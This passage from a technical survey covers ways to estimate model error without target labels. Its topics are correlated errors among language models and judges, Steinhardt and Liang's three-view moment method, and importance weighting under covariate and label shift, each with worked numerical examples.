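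Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of measurements for language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong. On HELM this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

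Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. On Hugging Face, sharing an architecture added 7.6 points to the rate, and sharing a company added 6.6. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Two HELM models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. They cite two other studies from 2025 with similar results, one of which also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

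Some of this agreement may not be error. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both find the right answer count as making the same mistake, and this will happen most often to the best models. A third data set, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, has a similar weakness. Each error is the difference between a model's rating and a human's. If the human rates a résumé too harshly, every model appears too generous on it, and the errors correlate even if the models have nothing in common.

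The rate at which models share wrong answers also leaves out how often they fail on the same questions, and this can matter more for estimating accuracy. With l possible answers and wrong answers spread evenly, the agreement identity becomes

(l·g_AB − 1)/(l − 1) = [(l·a − 1)/(l − 1)] × [(l·b − 1)/(l − 1)].

Suppose three models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. The table shows the identity's estimate for each model under different kinds of dependence.

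| Questions both get wrong | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Agreement | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (independent) | 33% (random) | 52% | 70% |
| 9% | 60% | 54% | 72% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% | 81% |
| 20% | 60% | 72% | 84% |

Sharing 60% of wrong answers (the HELM average) adds two points if the models fail on different questions, while failing on the same questions adds eleven. The 20% in the table is invented but not extreme, since the Google and Writer models both failed on about 22% of the questions.

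### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to mark the answers of another. In the simplest arrangement, the judge answers the question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. The judged accuracy is then just an agreement rate, and it differs from the true accuracy by

(share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer) − (share on which only the marked model is right).

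Suppose a judge that is right on 85% of questions grades a model that is right on 70%, marking an answer correct when it matches its own. If their errors were independent, the model alone would be right on 10.5% of questions and both would be wrong on 4.5%, so the judge would underrate the model by at least 6 points. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on HELM, where judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company. With independent errors, a judge can't overrate a model that gets more than half the questions right, so the judge and the model must often be wrong on the same questions. If the two in the example were both wrong on 12% of questions and gave the same wrong answer to 60% of these, the judge would report an accuracy of 70 + 7.2 − 3, or 74.2%. Judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they mark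 right answers as wrong when their own answers are wrong. Ranking models with a single judge therefore makes the gap between strong and weak ones look smaller than it is.

One can fit Dawid and Skene's model to the verdicts of a panel of judges, as researchers have done with language models as annotators. If two of three judges come from the same family, the accuracy estimates will be too high for those two and too low for the third, as they were for A, B and C. Since the model gives more weight to judges with higher estimated accuracy, its verdicts will also lean towards the mistakes that the related judges share.

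Researchers have modelled dependence in several ways that would apply to such a panel. Jaffe and colleagues' groups could represent families of judges, so that three models from one company would be treated as noisy versions of the same judge. GLAD and the other item-difficulty models would allow for questions that are hard for every judge. A third approach is to add human labels, as the study of programmers' comments about AI did. Groups make the most sense if judges share errors mainly within companies. But if the most accurate models share errors across companies, as Kim and colleagues found, a panel of the best available judges may be close to the case of a single teacher, in which no analysis of the verdicts can reveal the shared errors.

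Kim and colleagues recommend using true answers to calibrate the error rate separately for each pair of judge and model. Even if there is only enough money for a few labels, the labelled sample has to include questions on which the judges are unanimous as well as those that divide them, because the errors that judges share bias these estimates most.

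## Steinhardt and Liang (2016): risk from three independent views

A single classifier can replace three if its input splits into three parts that are independent given the true label. Steinhardt and Liang call these parts views. For example, a diagnostic model might use an X-ray, a blood test and a questionnaire, and if all three indicate the same disease, the diagnosis is probably right. Dawid and Skene used the same idea to estimate error rates, but only for raters who each give one of a few labels. Steinhardt and Liang extended it to losses that depend on continuous scores, without assuming that the scores follow a normal or any other known distribution.

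### The three-view assumption

The input x must split into x₁, x₂ and x₃, which are conditionally independent given the label y in the target population. The loss must also have the form

L = A(x) − f₁(x₁, y) − f₂(x₂, y) − f₃(x₃, y).

The term A(x) does not involve the label, so one can average it over unlabelled inputs. Each of the other terms depends on the label and a single view.

Logistic regression with log loss has this form. The model computes a score f_v(x_v, j) for each class j from each view v, adds the three scores to get a total s_j, and gives class j the probability exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i). Log loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, which equals A(x) = log Σ_i exp(s_i) minus the sum of the true class's three scores. For a patient whose totals are 2 for "ill" and 0 for "healthy", A(x) is log(e² + 1), or about 2.13, and the loss is about 0.13 if the patient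 is ill and 2.13 if not. A neural network also has this form if it processes each view separately and adds the scores at the end.

The error rate of the combined prediction does not have this form, because it depends on whether the true class has the highest total, which is not a sum of contributions from the views. But the average log loss limits the error rate. A wrong prediction gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so its log loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. An average log loss of 0.10 therefore implies an error rate of at most about 14%.

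### Equations for the moments

Let h_v be the list of scores that view v gives to the k classes. Its *conditional risk matrix* M_v contains the average score for class i when the true class is j:

(M_v)_ij = E[f_v(x_v, i) | y = j].

If each view simply votes for one class, M_v is a confusion matrix. With p_j for the prior of class j, the risk is

R = E[A(x)] − Σ_j p_j [(M₁)_jj + (M₂)_jj + (M₃)_jj].

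The priors and matrices involve the unknown label, but conditional independence ties them to averages that one can observe. Write μ_vj for column j of M_v, and ⊗ for the table of all products of the entries of two or more lists. Then

E[h_v] = Σ_j p_j μ_vj,

E[h_v ⊗ h_w] = Σ_j p_j μ_vj ⊗ μ_wj for two different views v and w,

E[h₁ ⊗ h₂ ⊗ h₃] = Σ_j p_j μ₁j ⊗ μ₂j ⊗ μ₃j.

The left-hand sides are the first, second and third moments of the scores, and the method of moments solves for the priors and matrices that reproduce them. Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade (2012), in *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models*, trace the approach to Karl Pearson, who used it in 1894 to separate a mixture of two normal distributions. Many later methods needed higher-order moments as the number of classes grew, and such moments are very hard to measure accurately. With three views, the first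 three moments are enough.

Steinhardt and Liang were more interested in the method's history in econometrics, where researchers use it when they will assume certain relations between variables but not a complete distribution. Dawid and Skene's likelihood requires the probability of every combination of outputs. Estimating these probabilities is manageable when each output is one of k labels, but estimating the full distribution of continuous scores would take a number of inputs that grows exponentially with k. The moment equations contain only averages within each class, so the shape of the distribution does not matter.

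### From moments to risk

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Run the model on the unlabelled inputs, and average A(x), the scores, and their products across two and three views.
2. Find the class priors and the columns of the three matrices that best reproduce the averages.
3. Assign the recovered columns to the class names in the way that gives the lowest risk.
4. Insert the priors and matrices into the formula for R.

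The third moments form a k × k × k array, or tensor, and the second step splits it into k simple tensors, one for each class. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) describes a standard way to do this. A linear transformation first makes the three views comparable, and the second moments supply coordinates in which the columns for different classes are perpendicular. The method then starts from a random vector, multiplies the tensor by it twice, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each round squares the ratio between the classes' weights in the vector, so the class with the largest initial weight soon dominates. A ratio of 1.2 to 1 grows to more than 300 to 1 after five rounds. The method then subtracts that class's simple tensor and repeats the process to find the next.

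Steinhardt and Liang point out that the third step is a standard matching problem. The Hungarian algorithm solves it in time proportional to k³, without trying every possible assignment, of which there are 3.6 million for ten classes.

### A case with two classes

Suppose there are two classes, and each view v gives class 1 a probability q_v and class 2 the rest. The loss is the sum, over the three views, of the probability given to the wrong class. The views are equally good: in each of them q_v averages a when the true class is 1 and b when it is 2. On a large unlabelled sample, the average of q₁ is 0.6, the average of q₁q₂ is 0.42, and the average of q₁q₂q₃ is 0.318. With p for the prior of class 1, the moment equations are

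pa + (1 − p)b = 0.6,

pa² + (1 − p)b² = 0.42,

pa³ + (1 − p)b³ = 0.318.

The second equation contains a² because q₁ and q₂ come from different views, which are independent within each class. The method never uses the average of q₁², which also depends on how widely the scores vary.

Both a and b are roots of some quadratic t² = ct + d. Averaging this over the two classes gives 0.42 = 0.6c + d, and multiplying it by t before averaging gives 0.318 = 0.42c + 0.6d. The solution is c = 1.1 and d = −0.24, so the quadratic is

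t² − 1.1t + 0.24 = 0,

with roots 0.8 and 0.3. The first moment equation then gives p = (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.6. Each view gives the wrong class an average probability of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the risk is three times that, 0.72. (For more classes, Anandkumar and colleagues replace the quadratic with an eigenvalue problem.)

The quadratic does not determine which root belongs to which class. If a is 0.3, b is 0.8 and p is 0.4, all three equations still hold, but the loss per view is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76 and the risk is 2.28. The same exchange of class names affects Dawid and Skene's model and Hui and Walter's tests. Steinhardt and Liang report the lowest risk over all assignments of names, here 0.72, and call it the *optimistic risk*. It equals the true risk only if, as they assume, no permutation of the class names would fit the model better.

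### Why two views are not enough

Without the third view, the example has two equations for three unknowns. A prior of 0.5 with averages of 0.845 and 0.355 also gives moments of 0.6 and 0.42. Every other prior from 0.27 to 0.86 gives the same two moments with suitable averages, and the loss per view ranges from 0.24 to 0.33 across these solutions. The third moment distinguishes them, since it is 0.318 in the example but would be 0.324 with a prior of 0.5.

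Anandkumar and colleagues give a similar example, based on a 1996 result by Chang. In one model, the two classes are equally common, and each view outputs 1 for 25% of one class and 75% of the other. In another model, the classes make up 71% and 29% of the inputs, and each view outputs 1 for 66% of the larger class and 11% of the smaller. Two views both output 1 on 31% of inputs under either model, but three views all output 1 on 21.9% of inputs under the first model and 20.5% under the second.

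The same problem arises with any number of classes, because a matrix of second moments can be split into simple matrices in many ways. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) stresses that matrix decomposition is often not enough to learn all the parameters of a latent-variable model. The corresponding tensor of third moments has only one such decomposition if no class's column is a linear combination of the others.

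### How many inputs the method needs

Steinhardt and Liang prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method recovers the priors and matrices to within ε, apart from the order of the classes, if the number of inputs is

m = poly(k, 1/p_min, 1/λ, τ) · log(2/δ)/ε²,

where "poly" stands for some polynomial in the quantities in brackets. The factor 1/ε² is the usual one in sampling, since halving the error takes four times as many inputs. The other quantities describe the problem.

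The quantity p_min is the prior probability of the rarest class. If a disease affects one patient in a thousand, 10,000 scans contain only about ten cases for estimating how the model performs on it. The quantity τ is the average of the sum of squared scores, and it grows with the variance of the loss.

The last quantity, λ, measures how easily the scores distinguish the classes. It is the smallest singular value of the three matrices, and it is zero if two classes have the same average scores in some view. In the two-class example it is about 0.5, the difference between 0.8 and 0.3. If the averages were 0.62 and 0.57, it would be about 0.05. The part of the third moment that determines the prior, p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)(a − b)³, would then be a thousand times smaller, because a − b is ten times smaller and is cubed. Measuring that part with the same relative precision would take about a million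 times as many inputs.

The required number of inputs, m, does not depend on the size of x, the number of parameters in the model, or how far the target is from the source. But the theorem describes only how m grows and does not give a usable sample size. Its proof relies on a bound by Anandkumar and colleagues in which m grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of classes. In the first version of the paper, Steinhardt and Liang say that growth seems roughly cubic in practice. For ten classes, k¹⁰ is ten billion and k³ is one thousand.

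### Sequences and subclasses

Some data naturally have three views. A hidden Markov model, for example, describes a sequence of unobserved labels, such as parts of speech. Each label depends only on the one before it and produces one observation, such as a word. A word, the words before it and the words after it are independent of one another given that word's label, so they serve as the three views. Steinhardt and Liang use this to estimate the log loss of a conditional random field, a model that predicts a whole sequence of labels. They write the loss as a sum over pairs of neighbouring labels minus a sum over single labels, and estimate each term separately.

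The paper's theorem does not apply as stated to the terms for pairs of labels. Given the first label of a pair, the earlier words carry no information about the second label, so all pairs with the same first label have the same column in that view's matrix, and λ is zero. Estimating the single labels first would probably avoid this problem.

Another extension deals with subclasses. Some people write 4 with an open top and others with a closed one, so the parts of an image are correlated even among images of a 4. In the two-class example, suppose that class 1 makes up 70% of inputs instead of 60%, and that a seventh of class 1 has an unusual style that every view scores at 0.3 on average, like class 2. The moments are still 0.6, 0.42 and 0.318, so the estimated loss per view is still 0.24, but the true loss is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.28.

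Steinhardt and Liang's remedy is a mediating variable z, which records the subclass as well as the class. In the example, z has three values, and the views are independent given z. The method must then distinguish three groups, but the average scores for the unusual style are the same as those for class 2. It therefore needs another feature from each view, such as stroke thickness, whose average differs between those two groups. The remedy works only for subclasses that someone has thought of and can measure.

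### Tests on interleaved digits

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on MNIST digits, which they altered so that the three-view assumption would hold. For each new image they chose a digit, drew three MNIST images of it at random, and took every third pixel from each. The three sets of pixels come from different images, so they are independent given the digit.

They trained a model on 10,000 such images and estimated its risk on 10,000 others with increasing distortion. The distortion multiplied each pixel's brightness by exp(a(d − 0.4)), where d is the distance from the centre, scaled to be at most 1, and a ran from 0 to 10. At a = 5, the brightness of the centre relative to the corners changed by a factor of about 150. They compared the method with the error on held-out source images and with the average entropy of the model's predictions, which would equal the log loss if the model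 were well calibrated. The paper presents the results as curves and gives no numerical errors. Steinhardt and Liang report that the tensor method estimated the risk accurately, and slightly better when a further optimisation reduced the mismatch in the moments.

Steinhardt and Liang also used the estimates to adapt the model to the distorted images. For logistic regression, the only unknown part of the risk is the average of the features that go with the true labels. Once this average has been estimated from the moments, finding good weights is an ordinary convex problem. Learning the weights this way takes roughly d times as many inputs as estimating the risk of a fixed model, where d is the number of weights. A "seed model" trained on the source is needed only to tell the classes apart.

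Under slight distortion, the adapted model did worse than the seed model, probably because of sampling error in the moments. As the distortion grew, it did far better than the seed model, and its performance stayed close to that of a model trained with labels on the distorted images. A seed model trained on only 300 labelled images also generally worked, although the results varied more. Sometimes the tensor decomposition gave a bad starting point, and Steinhardt and Liang then trained a different seed model with a smaller step size. They do not explain how a user without target labels would notice a bad starting point.

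Because the test constructs its inputs to have three independent views, it checks the calculation rather than the assumption. It shows that 10,000 images are enough for ten classes, despite the pessimistic bound in the proof, and that the search for a solution does not usually get stuck. It also shows that the method can estimate the error after a shift large enough to make the source error useless. It provides no evidence that natural inputs have three independent views. In an ordinary MNIST image, all the pixels share one writer's slant and pen, and interleaving three images removes that connection. Medical views have a similar problem, since a severe case is likely to look worse on the X-ray, in the blood test and in the questionnaire.

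### Two open questions

Steinhardt and Liang regard the three-view assumption as the most restrictive part of their work. They end by asking whether one can still estimate the risk if the views are somewhat dependent, and how many views that would take. They are optimistic because Balasubramanian and colleagues obtained results for normally distributed scores, which could arise from many slightly dependent parts.

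The example with the unusual style suggests that the kind of dependence matters as well as the amount. Even a hundred views would not reveal that style if each scored it like class 2, because the scores would have the same joint distribution as before. But this does limited damage if such inputs are rare. Dependence within known groups of views is less harmful and can be handled, for example, with Jaffe and colleagues' model for groups of related classifiers.

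In the two-class example, two independent views are enough for an upper bound on the risk, at least for the optimistic risk, since the loss per view cannot exceed 0.33. This holds even if one view is better than the other, as long as both have an average of 0.6. The bound exists because the scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far the class averages can move. Log loss scores have no such limits. In a footnote to the first version, Steinhardt and Liang connect the two-view problem with non-negative matrix factorisation and say that upper bounds are "likely possible".

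### The case for the method in AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Steinhardt co-wrote, presents five research problems about accidents with machine learning systems, including robustness to distributional change. A system should often perform well on new data, and it should detect when it is performing badly so it can act cautiously or ask a human. Systems at the time often did neither. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings would do very poorly on noisy ones and still assign high confidence to its mistakes. A medical classifier could give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody would check it.

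The paper raises a concern about methods that assume covariate shift, because unlabelled inputs cannot refute that assumption and a system that relies on it may fail silently. Assumptions about conditional independence are usually easier to test. With ten classes, three views supply 1,330 moments for 309 unknowns, so a poor fit would show that something is wrong, although a hidden subclass like the one above could still go unnoticed. A complete model of the data would also be testable, but such models can perform very badly when slightly wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* therefore recommends partially specified models, which make assumptions about some aspects of a distribution and leave the rest open, and gives unsupervised risk estimation as an example.

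The paper's main argument for risk estimation is that it might cope with very large changes in the data. If the new data look nothing like the training data, accurate predictions may be impossible, but a risk estimator only has to report a high risk. In *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, a talk at a Future of Life Institute workshop, Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2017) add that a low average error is not enough. A system that errs on 1% of inputs may encounter those inputs far more often if an adversary looks for them, or if an agent's own search for high reward leads to them. Estimating the risk on the new distribution would reveal the problem, provided the unlabelled sample includes such inputs.

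The argument about large changes is weaker than it seems for the three-view method, which works only if the scores still carry some information about the label. A model that has failed completely may give the same scores to every class. Suppose that all three views give class 1 a probability of 0.95 on every input. The loss per view is close to 0.05 if nearly every input belongs to class 1, and close to 0.95 if nearly every input belongs to class 2. The moments are identical in both cases, and the optimistic risk is the lower figure. This is the confident, silent failure that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns about, though a user could at least notice that λ is zero and discard the estimate.

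Steinhardt and Liang (2016) doubt whether partially specified models can scale from simple situations to the complex ones in which people use machine learning. They propose a practical test of whether a single method can consistently estimate performance, or bounds on it, on new distributions across speech, sentiment analysis and vision. Passing would be a reason to trust the method. The experiment with interleaved digits is far more limited than this test.

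## Reweighting labelled data for covariate and label shift, 2000 to 2026

A hospital with labelled cases can estimate a model's error at another clinic without independent views or independent classifiers. It weights its cases to match the mix of cases at the clinic, then measures the error on the weighted cases. Pollsters do the same when they have interviewed too few young people. The right weights depend on which part of the distribution is the same in both places.

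### Covariate shift: weighting by the density ratio

Write p_s for the source distribution and p_t for the target. The target risk is

R_t(f) = ∫ p_t(x) Σ_y p_t(y|x) L(y, f(x)) dx.

Under covariate shift, p_t(y|x) equals p_s(y|x). Substituting this, then multiplying and dividing by p_s(x), gives

R_t(f) = E_s[w(x) · L(y, f(x))], with w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x).

To estimate the target risk, one multiplies the loss on each labelled source example by its *importance weight* w(x) and averages the results. Survey statisticians have used such weights since the 1950s. Hidetoshi Shimodaira used them in 2000 to fit models under covariate shift, and Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller used them in 2007 to estimate error by cross-validation.

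The diagnostic model discussed earlier errs on 2% of patients under fifty and 12% of older ones. Younger patients make up 80% of the hospital's cases and 30% of the clinic's, so their weight is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the weight of older patients is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted error is 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.12 = 9%, which is the model's true error at the clinic.

With many features, one can't simply count how common each kind of patient is. A standard solution is to train a second classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. If h(x) is its probability that x comes from the target, the weight is

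w(x) = (n_s/n_t) · h(x)/(1 − h(x)),

where n_s and n_t are the sample sizes. With 1,000 patients from each place, 700 of the 900 older patients come from the clinic, so h is 7/9 and the weight is again 3.5.

### Large weights and missing data

Suppose only 1% of the hospital's patients were over fifty. The clinic's error would still be 9%, but an older patient would have a weight of 70. Among 1,000 labelled patients about ten would be older, and each mistake on one of them would add seven points to the estimate. The estimate would be 0.6% with no such mistakes, 7.6% with one and 14.6% with two. Its standard error would be 7.7 points, about what 14 labelled patients from the clinic would give. The variance of the weights can be infinite, for example when the inputs are normally distributed and their variance is at least twice as large in the target as in the source.

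Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, credit Shimodaira with observing that exact weights, although unbiased in large samples, may vary so much that slightly biased weights work better. One remedy is to cap the weights, and Leest and colleagues cap them at 5. In the example, this cap would make the estimate more stable, but its expected value would fall to about 3.4%, which is far too low, even after rescaling the weights to average 1.

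If the hospital had no patients over fifty, their weight would be undefined and they would never enter the sum. The younger patients would each have a weight of 0.3, giving an estimated error of 0.6%, or 2% after rescaling the weights to average 1. The true error could be anything from 0.6% to 70.6%, because the hospital has no data on how the model performs for patients over fifty, who make up 70% of the clinic's patients. The problem can be detected before rescaling because the weights average 0.3, whereas correct weights average 1 when the source covers the whole target.

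Lack of overlap can also ruin the estimate when the feature that doesn't overlap has no effect on the model's errors. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel et al., 2021) gives an example in which one feature lies between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target, but does not affect the loss. Every source example then has a weight of zero, so the estimated risk is zero. The date of a scan could have this effect if all the hospital's scans were older than the clinic's.

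### Weighting by slices

Chen and colleagues avoid irrelevant features by asking the user which properties have shifted. The user writes *slicing functions*, which are yes-or-no tests such as whether an image is blurry or a sentence contains "not". Each labelled example is weighted by p_t(g)/p_s(g) instead of p_t(x)/p_s(x), where g(x) is its list of answers. This gives the right error if the slices cover every shifted property that affects the model's errors.

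Even a few dozen slices allow too many combinations to count, so Mandoline gives the weights a simple form:

w(g) = exp(δ · φ(g)) / E_s[exp(δ · φ(g))].

Here φ(g) contains the slicing functions' answers and the product of each pair that the user marks as related. The coefficients δ make the weighted source average of φ match the target average. If some slicing functions are unreliable, the algorithm can account for this using the user's estimates of how often each is right. The error bound has separate terms for shifts that the slices miss, errors in the reliability estimates, and sampling error, which grows with the largest weight.

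The table gives estimation errors, in percentage points, on three tasks. The first is classifying faces as male or female when the share of blurry images rises from 1% to 30%. The second is detecting toxic comments when the identity groups they mention change in frequency. The third is judging whether one sentence follows from another. For this task, labels from the single-genre collection SNLI are used to estimate the accuracy of eight models on the more varied MNLI. Kernel mean matching, one of the baselines, weights the source data so that its average features match those of the target.

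| Method | Faces (ResNet-50) | Toxic comments | SNLI to MNLI, average | SNLI to MNLI, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.74 | 1.62 | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| Source–target classifier | 0.53 | 0.03 | 5.5 | 17.9 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.76 | 1.25 | 5.7 | 14.6 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The faces and comments are easy cases for Mandoline, because the researchers created the shifts by changing the frequencies of the properties they used as slices. The slices needn't be exact, though, since simple keyword searches for the identity groups gave an error of 0.10 points on the comments. The shift from SNLI to MNLI is a better test, because nobody could list everything that differs between the two collections. Its slices record only the predicted class and how uncertain the model was. Mandoline therefore assumes that a prediction with a given uncertainty is as likely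 to be right on MNLI as on SNLI, which is close to the assumption behind estimates from calibrated confidence.

A harder test used HANS, where the second sentence always reuses words from the first. Such a sentence fails to follow from the first only 1.7% of the time in SNLI, but half the time in HANS. Word overlap alone therefore does not satisfy the covariate-shift assumption, and using it as the only slice gave an estimate that was off by 16.9 points. Adding slices for negation, sentence structure and model uncertainty reduced this to 5.9. A fine-tuned source–target classifier was off by only 1.2 points, or 0.6 when Mandoline used its output as another slice. But Chen and colleagues had moved 1% of HANS, with labels, into the source, and the classifier separated them perfectly from the other source examples, so both estimates effectively came from a small labelled sample of the target.

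### Tabular models in deployment

Banks and public agencies mostly use models on tables with a modest number of columns, where density ratios are easier to estimate than for images. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) use these ratios in a three-step method, PAPE, to recalibrate the model for the target. Three of the four work for NannyML, which makes monitoring software.

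1. Train a source–target classifier and compute the weight of each labelled source example.
2. Using these weights, fit a function c that converts the model's score f(x) into the probability that the label is 1.
3. Average over the target inputs, counting c(f(x)) where the model predicts 1 and 1 − c(f(x)) where it predicts 0. The result is the estimated accuracy.

The estimate differs from the true accuracy by at most the average calibration error of c on the target. It should also vary less than a weighted error rate, because it replaces individual 0-or-1 labels with a smooth function of the score.

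Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on five tasks from the US census, such as predicting income, in each of the 50 states. They trained five kinds of model on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on data from 2016, and estimated performance on 36,557 batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. The table gives each estimator's average error in units of the standard error of a batch. For a model with 80% accuracy, one unit is about 0.9 percentage points.

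| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Calibration without weights | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Random variation between batches would cause an error of about 0.8 even if a model's performance never changed, so PAPE is close to the best one could expect. But the shifts were mild. At 80% accuracy, PAPE improves on the unadjusted estimate by about 0.6 percentage points and on plain weighting by less than 0.1. Białek and colleagues add that the unadjusted estimate is good enough when performance changes by no more than two standard errors. Like any weighting method, PAPE needs overlap between source and target, and it works best with few features.

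Amoukou and colleagues choose the most even weights that make the source match the target on selected averages. The solution has the same exponential form as Mandoline's weights, and with reliable slices the two optimisation problems are identical. The difference is that their method, EPA, needs no user to write slices. It divides each input feature and the model's prediction into ten bins and matches the share of cases in every bin. On 292 covariate shifts in three datasets, EPA's average error was between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on the size of the shift, compared with 0.015 to 0.028 for a source–target classifier. (The quantity they estimate is the average gap between the predicted probability and the 0-or-1 label.)

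### Label shift: finding the new class prior

Under label shift the confusion matrix stays the same, and the weight of a labelled example is p_t(y)/p_s(y). Labelled source data provide the denominator, but the numerator is unknown. Lee, Ma and Zhao note in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) that the label shift assumption is reasonable when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

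Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018, finds the new prior from predicted labels alone. Suppose that a classifier is right on 90% of class 1 and 80% of class 2, and that class 1 makes up 70% of the source. Its source accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 87%. On the target, it predicts class 1 for 41% of inputs. If π is the target prior of class 1, these predictions consist of correct answers on class 1 and mistakes on class 2:

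0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.41.

This gives π = 0.30, and the target accuracy is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 83%. With more classes, each predicted label gives one such equation, and solving them means inverting the confusion matrix.

The inversion fails if the classifier's outputs don't depend on the class. With two classes, sampling error in the predicted share is divided by a₁ + a₂ − 1, where a₁ and a₂ are the class accuracies. This divisor is 0.7 in the example, so 1,000 target inputs give the prior a standard error of 0.02. That error has little effect on the accuracy estimate, because the class accuracies differ by only ten points. But the estimate also depends on how well the hospital measured the class accuracies. If the hospital had 1,000 labelled source examples, the standard error of the estimated accuracy would be 1.9 points, nearly all of it from the 300 examples in class 2.

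Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker had proposed a different method in 2002, which uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its predicted labels. It is an EM algorithm like Dawid and Skene's, except that only the prior changes from round to round:

w_i(y) ∝ [p_t(y)/p_s(y)] · p_s(y | x_i),

p_t(y) = (1/n) Σ_i w_i(y).

The algorithm starts from the source prior, adjusts each input's class probabilities for the current estimate of the target prior, and averages them to get the next estimate. In the example, using only each input's predicted label gives successive estimates of 0.70, 0.51, 0.40 and 0.36, which converge to 0.30. Full probabilities contain more information than labels and can give a more precise answer, but they must be well calibrated on the source, whereas black-box shift estimation needs only the confusion matrix.

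Donmez and colleagues use the equation for π to find the confusion matrix from a known prior. A hospital with labelled source data and a disease registry has estimates of both, so it can use the equation to check them. If the registry's prior is 0.50 but the predictions imply 0.30, either the registry is wrong or the confusion matrix has changed.

### Efficient estimation under label shift

One can also estimate the target error without first estimating the prior. Give each prediction a cost m, chosen so that the average cost within each class equals the classifier's error rate on that class. In the example, the costs of predicting class 1 and class 2 must satisfy

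0.9m₁ + 0.1m₂ = 0.1,

0.2m₁ + 0.8m₂ = 0.2.

The solution is m₁ = 0.086 and m₂ = 0.229. Their average over the target predictions is 0.41 × 0.086 + 0.59 × 0.229 = 0.17, which matches the accuracy of 83%.

Lee and colleagues build on this idea. Applied to classification error, their estimator has the form

(average of m(x) over the target) + (average of ρ(y) · [L(y, f(x)) − m(x)] over the source),

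where ρ(y) stands for p_t(y)/p_s(y). If ρ is correct, the second term corrects any bias in m. If m has the right average within each class, the second term averages to zero whatever ρ is. An earlier method by the same researchers relied on this and used a guess for ρ, but a bad guess made the estimate very imprecise. The 2025 method starts from a guess and uses the same procedure to replace it with a better estimate. They prove that the final estimator has the smallest variance possible in large samples, within a broad class of estimators. It also works for continuous outcomes, where there is no finite confusion matrix to invert. It still depends on the label-shift assumption, however.

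### When the assumed shift is wrong

Garg and colleagues point out that the same labelled source data and target inputs can fit both covariate shift and label shift, and that the target error generally differs between the two. A method that is correct for one kind of shift is therefore wrong for the other.

Suppose that 10% of patients at the source hospital are ill. The classifier that detects 80% of the sick and clears 95% of the healthy then flags 12.5% of patients there. At another hospital it flags 27.5%. Under label shift, the rate is higher because a larger share of patients are ill. Under covariate shift, with the flag as the only input, a flagged patient is instead as likely to be ill as at the source hospital.

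| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 19.3% | 30.0% |
| False alarms, as a share of all patients | 9.9% | 3.5% |
| Missed cases, as a share of all patients | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| Error rate | 11.6% | 9.5% |

The error rates differ by only two points, but the number of missed cases differs by a factor of more than three. In the earlier example, the two assumptions give almost the same accuracy (83.1% and 83.0%) but imply priors of 0.51 and 0.30. An accurate estimate of overall error is therefore not evidence that the assumption behind it is right.

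Features and labels may also shift together. *Sparse joint shift* allows the labels and a few features to change, as long as the remaining features keep the same distribution given those few and the label. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) introduced SEES, a method for this case. Amoukou and colleagues tested SEES by splitting datasets on one feature and changing the share of positive labels from 20% in the source to 50% in the target. The table gives the average error of each estimate, using the stronger version of SEES.

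| Increase in the model's error | Source–target classifier | SEES | EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 to 0.15 | 0.128 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.098 | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.203 | 0.127 | 0.034 |
| 0.27 to 0.34 | 0.249 | 0.222 | 0.064 |

Weights from the source–target classifier missed most of the increase, as expected when the labelling rule has changed. EPA's success is harder to explain, because its weights also depend only on the inputs and so cannot change the frequency of a label given an input. EPA's error bound includes the lowest combined error any single model could achieve on source and target. Amoukou and colleagues say this term vanishes under label shift if some model can represent the common labelling rule, but source and target have no common rule when the classes overlap. If the best model errs on 10% of each population, the bound allows an estimation error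 of at least 20 points. The evidence for EPA under joint shift is therefore mainly experimental.

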